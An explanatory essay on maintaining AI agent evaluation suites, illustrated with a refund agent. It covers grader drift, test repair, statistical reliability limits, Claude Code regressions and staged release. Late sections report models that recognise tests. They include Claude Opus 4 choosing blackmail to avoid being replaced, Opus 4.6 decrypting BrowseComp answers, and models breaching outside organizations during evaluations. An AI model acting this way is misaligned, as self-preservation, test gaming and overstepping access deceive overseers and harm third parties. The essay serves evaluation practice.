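Once a team fixes the grader, its new scores aren't comparable with its old ones. If the team saved the old agent version's conversations, it can regrade them with the corrected grader without running the agent. If it also rewrote the task, it has to run the old version again, because the saved conversations come from a different task. That may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model. Ordinary software has this problem to a lesser extent. When Labuschagne and colleagues reran builds that were a few years old, they had to discard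 32% of them, mostly because the build needed software or features that were no longer available.

A language model used as a grader can change when its provider updates it. The team could keep, say, 100 hand-graded conversations and run the grader on them after every update. Anthropic recommends comparing model graders closely with human experts, using a separate grader for each criterion, and allowing the grader to answer "Unknown". It also suggests checking whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on a task.

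According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is usually broken. A grader that accepts everything is harder to notice because its task always passes, and people mostly investigate failures. The team can look for such graders by running each grader on a saved conversation that should fail, or by using the deliberate faults from the discussion of mutants.

### When the right answer changes

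Suppose the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 45. In three of the six refund cases, two with 41-day-old orders and one with a 31-day-old order, the correct answer changes from refusal to refund. If the team updates only those three answers, the correct answer in all six cases will be a refund, and an agent that refunds every customer will get a perfect score.

The team also has to change the order dates. The 41-day-old orders become 56 days old, and the pair at the deadline moves from 30 and 31 days to 45 and 46. The suite then tests the new rule as thoroughly as it tested the old one. Repairs to ordinary tests also usually involve more than correcting the expected answer. Pinto and colleagues found that just 10% of the repairs in their study changed only the checks. Almost half added a call to the program, and almost half removed one.

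This is a problem for tools that repair tests automatically. Pinto and colleagues describe one, by Daniel and co-authors, that had seven ways to repair a test, six of which changed the failing check. One replaced the expected value with whatever the program now returned. Used on the refund agent, that repair would make a wrongful refund the expected outcome, so the test would pass despite the fault it was meant to catch.

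The team could write the dates relative to the deadline, so that a test always uses an order one day too old. This saves work when the rule changes. But if someone types 300 instead of 30 in the shop's settings, the tests will use the wrong number too and still pass. At least one test should contain the actual number of days, and someone who knows the policy should approve any change to that number.

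Fixed calendar dates cause a simpler problem. An order dated 1 March is 12 days old on 13 March and 377 days old a year later, so a test that expects the agent to refund it will eventually fail even if the agent and the refund policy haven't changed. The test needs either a fake clock or an order created shortly before each trial.

Agents that search the web have the same trouble with facts. Anthropic gives "What was Company X's Q3 revenue?" as a question with a single correct answer, but a year later it may refer to a different quarter. Adding the year to the question fixes that. For questions about pages that change often, the team could save copies and have the agent search those.

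Saved tool replies go out of date too. If the test environment still has the delivery company's old status codes, the agent can pass every test while failing with real orders. The team needs to compare its saved replies with recent ones from time to time and update them when the format or wording has changed.

### When every task passes

A capability eval stops measuring progress once the agent passes every solvable task. According to Anthropic, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose to more than 80% within about a year, from either 30% or 40% (its guide gives both). Near the top of the scale, even a large improvement in a model may add only a few points. Qodo, which makes code review software, was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 at first because its evals tested single attempts at short tasks. The model had improved on longer tasks, so Qodo wrote new evals for those.

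A regression suite is meant to pass completely. When it does, it can still detect a large drop, but it can't show which of two good versions is safer. If 50 tasks pass five trials each, the 250 passes are compatible with an average failure rate of up to 1.2% on those tasks. A version that fails in 1 conversation out of 100 and one that fails in 1 out of 1,000 would probably both pass almost every trial.

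The suite also gets more expensive as it grows. If the shop adds one group of six cases a month and runs each case 59 times, a full check after three years takes 12,744 trials, which costs $382 at 3 cents a trial or $63,720 at $5. Running only five trials of each case after routine edits would cut the cost to $32 or $5,400 but usually miss a fault as rare as the refund agent's.

Deleting tests because they never fail would be a mistake, since a useful test can go years without finding anything. In the data of Labuschagne and colleagues, 85% of the tests that failed did so only once. Even in a build that failed, the average test had a 0.38% chance of failing.

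The same researchers compared how often each test found a bug with how often it needed repair. In nine of 28 projects, tests needed repair more often than they found bugs, on average. This comparison leaves out bugs that developers caught by running the tests on their own computers before sharing their code, so it probably undervalues the tests.

### Prompts with no tests

Many agent projects have hardly any tests for the prompt, which is a more basic problem than keeping old tests correct.

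Hasan and colleagues examined 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. They manually sorted a sample of the test functions by the part of the agent each one tested. Tools and the code that coordinates the work accounted for over 70% of the testing, while the parts where the model plans its steps accounted for less than 5%. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests, and about 1% used DeepEval, a tool for grading language model output.

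Hasan and colleagues call the lack of prompt tests a critical blind spot. They illustrate it with an imaginary smart-home agent that turns on the lights when someone says it is too dark to read. After an unannounced model update, the agent sometimes asks whether the person would like the reading lamp on instead. Both responses are reasonable, but the second adds a step for the user. The developer's tests compare exact strings, so they can't detect the difference.

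The 1% figure probably understates how much testing goes on. It counts only Python functions whose names begin with "test_", in files that follow the same convention. It misses evals that a team keeps in data files or runs through a vendor's website. Test functions also differ in size, since one can run 50 tasks with 59 trials each while another checks that a tool adds two numbers.

Other evidence still suggests the gap is real. To choose applications to study, Hasan and colleagues started with 7,397 GitHub projects that use an agent framework. They filtered out copies, one-person projects and short-lived or inactive ones, which left 1,144, then dropped 705 of those because they had fewer than two test files. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, including their evaluation scripts, configuration files and documentation,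 and still found few tests for unusual inputs, deliberate attacks or failures that develop over several tool calls. Private companies may do better, but neither study had access to their tests.

Untested prompts become harder to maintain as they grow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 51.5% of its deployed agents have prompts under 500 tokens, while 12.1% have prompts over 10,000. The percentages fit a sample of 33 agents, so the 12.1% may be only four agents. In interviews, developers suggested that prompts grow long as teams add exceptions, policies and safeguards.

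Suppose that in 2026 the shop adds a sentence about illness because its model keeps making the same mistake. By 2028, a newer model may not need the sentence, but nobody will dare delete it without a test. If the team kept the illness cases, it can remove the sentence and run the trials to see whether the mistake returns. A new colleague can also learn from the tests why the sentence was there.

### Retiring, repairing or keeping a test

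When a test fails, someone should read the conversation before changing anything. A program can find tests that mention an old deadline or a renamed tool, but it can't determine whether the shop meant to change its policy.

| What the team finds | What to do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has dropped the rule | Delete the test and the matching sentence in the prompt | The person responsible for the rule |
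| The rule has changed | Change the inputs as well as the expected outcomes | The person responsible for the rule |
| A tool has a new name but does the same job | Update the name in the tests | A program, if saved conversations keep their grades |
| The agent reached the right outcome by another route | Loosen the check, unless the rules require that route | An engineer who has read the conversation |
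| The grader rejected a good answer | Fix the grader and grade the saved conversations again | An engineer and someone who knows the rule |
| The test has passed for a year | Run fewer trials after routine edits, and all of them before a release | A program, except for the most serious failures |
| Two tests look like duplicates | Delete one only if the other catches the same planted faults | An engineer |

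Removing duplicate tests takes care because code coverage can make a useful test look redundant. Labuschagne and colleagues describe an experiment by Koochakzadeh and Garousi on a suite of 82 tests. Based on coverage alone, 52 were redundant, but removing them cut the suite's mutation score by 31%. When a tester reviewed the candidates, only 11 tests were removed and the score stayed the same. In the refund suite, the customer with flu and the customer with a sick child use the same prompt and tools, so one test would look redundant by coverage even if the agent treats the two customers differently.

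The team should also avoid changing the prompt and the expected answer in the same edit. Labuschagne and colleagues couldn't tell what had caused the 22% of failures that developers fixed by changing both the program and the tests. A team that changes both at once will have the same trouble with its own records. If a prompt edit makes a test fail, the person who wrote the edit has an obvious reason to think the test is wrong, so somebody else should approve any change to the expected answer.

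Anthropic tried several ways of dividing this work and found it most effective to have a dedicated team own the shared testing software while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks and ran the evals. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, with a coding agent to help them write the files.

Each group of tests should have a named owner, though a small shop doesn't need a dedicated team. Whoever decides the refund policy should own the refund cases, with an engineer looking after the simulated customers and the grader. When the owner leaves, somebody else has to take over. Otherwise, the next time a refund case fails, the engineer will have to guess whether the agent or the test is wrong.

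## Whether passing tests predict behaviour in the open world

Suppose the team keeps its test suite up to date and the refund agent passes every test. Whether the team can conclude that the agent will treat next week's customers properly depends a lot on how it chose the tests. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied when software tests justify this kind of conclusion.

### Sampling tests from real use

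John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, built his method on the operational profile, a list of all the operations users perform with a system and how likely each one is. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, he describes a service that forwards phone calls. Its testers gave 17% of their 500 test cases, or 85, to fax calls, to match the profile. During testing, the software then picks operations at random in roughly the same proportions. Musa says the proportions are usually easy to find in business plans or the records of an earlier release, and that a rough profile is far better than none.

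According to Musa, customers reported a tenth as many problems after AT&T applied the method to a telephone switch. He taught courses in the method, and he doesn't say what else changed between releases.

A team can estimate a failure rate from tests chosen this way. If the shop draws 500 conversations at random from its real traffic, simulates them and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 0.6% of such conversations. The calculation is the same as for 59 clean trials of one task.

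That figure covers the whole mix of conversations, so a fault in a small part of it may go unnoticed. If 1% of conversations involve a late request and an illness, the sample contains about five of them. If the agent fails in 5% of such conversations, the team has only a 22% chance of seeing a wrongful refund in the sample. The figure also counts a curt reply the same as a leaked address.

The estimate applies only to the environment it came from. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. If the shop starts selling medical equipment, more of its customers will mention illness, and the shop will need a new sample.

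Changing the software weakens the evidence too. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much harm it does. They see a long run of the changed program without a failure as the only way to regain confidence. They also calculate that, to an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for some period without failing has a one-half chance of lasting another period of the same length. By that reasoning, an agent that has gone a month without leaking an address has an even chance of going a second month, but a team that edits its prompt every day never runs the same version for a month.

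People are also harder to simulate than machines. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers can often simulate well-understood physical systems accurately, but that people who use business software start doing things its designers never imagined. An agent that accepts any request in plain language is probably used in unexpected ways more often than most business software.

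### Failure rates too low to test

Some failures are so serious that 0.6% would be far too high. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, worked out how much testing the strictest requirements would take. If the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight has to be one in a billion, the average time to a failure is

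$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10} \text{ hours}.$$

Testers would have to run one copy of the system for more than a million years before they could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still have to wait 114 years, and one failure isn't enough for a good estimate.

Butler and Finelli rejected two shortcuts. One was to record how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and extend the trend. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

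The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm independence at very low failure rates without the impossibly long tests that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

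The shop would face the same problem if a second model had to approve each refund. Suppose the agent grants 5% of the late requests from customers who have been ill, and the second model approves 5% of the requests it should block. If the errors are independent, the shop pays only 0.25% of these requests. But a moving story about a hospital might cause both models to make the same error, and then the rate could stay close to 5%. The team has to test the two models together to measure the actual rate.

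A shop can tolerate most of its agent's failures more often than aviation standards would allow. Lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology list targets that Musa proposed: one failure in 100 hours if a failure costs $100, one in 1,000 hours if it costs $1,000, and one in a billion hours if it could kill hundreds of people. Each target works out to an expected loss of about $1 an hour. At that rate, the agent could wrongly refund $80 about once every 80 hours, which the shop can easily test for.

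Showing that the agent leaks an address less than once in a million conversations would take about 3 million trials without a leak, which would cost $90,000 at 3 cents a trial or $15 million at $5. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. The shop would do better to restrict the agent's tools so that they return only the current customer's details, and check that restriction with ordinary tests.

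### Why past failures are a poor sample

Musa's method includes regression tests, but they are separate from the tests that the software picks at random from the profile. A regression suite that grows out of complaints has a very different mix from real use. Here is how that might look for the shop, with invented figures:

| Conversation | Share of real use | Share of suite | Fails before the fix | Fails after the fix |
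|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a delivery | 70% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Refund within 30 days | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Late refund, no illness | 9% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Late refund, illness | 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

The fix cuts the failure rate on the suite from about 3% to 0.7%. In real use, the rate falls only from 0.69% to 0.65%, because illness rarely comes up. The fix may still be well worth making, since those failures cost the shop money, but the team would be wrong to tell its managers that the agent now fails a quarter as often in real use.

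Littlewood and Strigini define the "size" of a fault as the probability that it causes a failure on a random input. They cite Adams, who found that about 30% of the faults in the systems he studied would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults without users noticing any difference. The number of failures a team has fixed and turned into tests is therefore a poor measure of how reliable the agent has become.

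If the team knows how common each kind of conversation is, it can correct for the suite's mix by weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of real use. This doesn't work for kinds of conversation missing from the suite, because they have no measured failure rate. The suite can still detect changes in the behaviour it covers. It makes sense to give serious failures more tests than their share of real use, and Musa also adjusted his proportions to allow for critical operations.

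### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. It is an unusually detailed account of regressions that reached users despite extensive testing.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's evals, medium effort had been much faster on most tasks and slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the default to high.

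InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that the internal evals caught none of the three problems. That is a little unfair in this case, because the evals did detect the drop, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. More evals of the same kind wouldn't have shown how much users would mind, but an A/B test comparing user satisfaction at each setting, especially on difficult work, might have.

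The change of 26 March contained an ordinary programming bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. It also stores the conversation temporarily in a cache, which makes repeated requests cheaper. After an hour without activity, the conversation is no longer in the cache, and resuming the session is expensive. Anthropic decided to make the first request smaller by deleting the old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of the bug, the program deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session.

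The agent kept working but had less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Their usage limits also seemed to run out faster, probably because the repeated deletions kept the cache from working.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

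An ordinary regression test could have caught this bug. It would set a fake clock forward by more than an hour, send three messages and check that the second and third requests still contained the reasoning produced since the session resumed. A test that sent only one message would have passed, because deleting the reasoning once was the intended behaviour. The model's random choices don't matter in such a test, so one trial is enough.

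Anthropic calls these resumed sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, had 11 idle sessions open when he read this, and estimates that he spends more time in them than in new ones. He is one heavy user, so his habits don't show how common idle sessions are, but they are an example of behaviour that a profile based on tasks alone would miss. Such a profile might include fixing a bug or writing a test, but probably not leaving a session idle and resuming it later.

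The last change, made on 16 April, was a line in the system prompt. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so the line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, but together with other changes to the prompt, the line made the agent's code worse. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

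Anthropic doesn't say how many evals were in that broader set or how many trials it ran. The more evals it ran, the more likely one was to show a drop by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation because two models showed a similar drop. If 3% means a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 3,200 trials of each version to detect it at the error rates Bhardwaj used. A broad suite with many trials could have caught the problem before release, but twenty tasks taken from past complaints almost certainly couldn't have.

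The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to point to a vague and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

Anthropic has since announced several remedies:

- More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.
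- It will run a broad suite of evals on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Its automatic code reviewer will see more of the related code.
- Any change that might make the agent less intelligent will go through a broader set of evals, a trial period and a gradual release.

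The first remedy addresses the difference between the staff and customer versions. The prompt evals address the length limit, provided they include enough trials to detect a drop of a few percent. Anthropic tested the code reviewer by rerunning it on the changes that contained the caching bug. Given the extra code to read, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. However, Anthropic already knew where the bug was, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on harmless changes.

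### Models that recognise a test

An ordinary program behaves better in a test only if somebody writes code to make it do so, as Volkswagen's engineers did for emissions tests. A language model may notice that it is being tested even if nobody intended it to.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from each source, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one test and one example of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both Gemini and people did better when the transcripts came from agents.

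Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

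A more recent example involves BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that on two of the benchmark's 1,266 problems, Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers. Two cases are few, but a model that recognises a test will rarely leave such clear evidence.

Nobody has measured this for the refund agent, but it could mislead the team. Suppose the agent recognises 60% of the simulated customers as simulated, perhaps because their messages are too tidy, and always follows the policy with them. With the rest, it still grants 5% of late refund requests. The measured failure rate is then 2%, and 59 trials have a 70% chance of revealing the fault, compared with 95% if the agent failed at the 5% rate throughout.

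Comparing two versions of an agent helps if both recognise the tests equally often. A new model may recognise them at a different rate, so a higher pass rate could mean that it follows the policy better or that it recognises tests better. The team can make its tests harder to recognise by starting from real conversations, with personal details replaced, and by giving the agent a database that looks like the real one.

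### Tests that affect real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. A misconfigured test of ordinary software can also do damage, such as by emailing real customers, but it runs only the steps a programmer wrote. An agent chooses its own steps, so its team can't list in advance everything a test run might do.

This makes realism risky. Anthropic advises teams to make the agent in an eval work much like the agent in production, and a realistic environment also gives the agent fewer clues that it is in a test. But if the shop connects the test agent to its real payment system, one wrong decision could move real money. It is safer to copy the systems and block the test agent's access to everything else. The team should also check that block with an ordinary test before each run, because the agent may ignore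 a prompt instruction to stay inside the test environment.

### Monitoring and staged release

Monitoring real use avoids several of these problems because the customers and their mix of requests are real, and the agent isn't in a test. But customers encounter a regression before the team does. To limit the damage, a team can release a change in stages, perhaps to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and stop if something looks wrong.

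A staged release works well against large, obvious faults. Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations a day, a new version fails in 20% of them, and the team takes three days to notice. A full release would cause about 600 failures, and a release to 1% of customers would cause about 6. During the 1% release, the team would have to read the conversations to find the fault, since six failures are too few to show up on a chart.

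Small declines are much harder to detect. If a regression raises the share of customers who press thumbs-down from 5% to 6%, the team needs about 8,900 conversations with each version to detect it reliably. With 10% of customers on the new version, that takes 89 days. Splitting customers equally would shorten it to 18 days, but either way about 8,900 conversations would go through the worse version.

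The Claude Code case gives some idea of how long detection takes in practice. The lower reasoning effort was in use for 34 days, the caching bug for 15 and the length limit for 4. These periods include not only detection but also the time Anthropic took to investigate and decide. In its account, Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce, and doesn't mention any automatic alarm. This is one company's experience with three regressions, all released before the stricter process it has since announced.

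Anthropic warns in its guide to evals that this kind of feedback is sparse, comes from a self-selected group and favours severe problems. It also depends on someone watching the agent. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ points out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but may miss it in an automated process until several tasks later.

A team can use records of an agent's actions to detect a change in its behaviour without waiting for complaints. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from reading and researching first towards editing first. This fits the complaints, although InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims. A team could track a similar measure automatically and compare the old and new versions during a staged release. It would still have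 to check whether the work had got worse, because an agent that reads less may have become more efficient.

Spotify's record of rolling back experiments is the best evidence that live experiments catch regressions that other tests miss. But none of these companies reports how many regressions its monitoring missed. That number is hard to obtain because unnoticed regressions are not recorded. A company could estimate it by deliberately releasing small, harmless faults and checking whether anyone notices them, much as a team checks its tests with mutants.

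The shop's most useful form of monitoring may be to grade a random sample of live conversations each week, whether or not anyone has complained. This is the kind of sample Musa wanted, and the team doesn't have to guess the profile. About 300 sampled conversations without a failure would show that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of conversations. Only about three of those 300 would be late requests involving illness, so the team also needs an automatic check that compares every refund with the order date.
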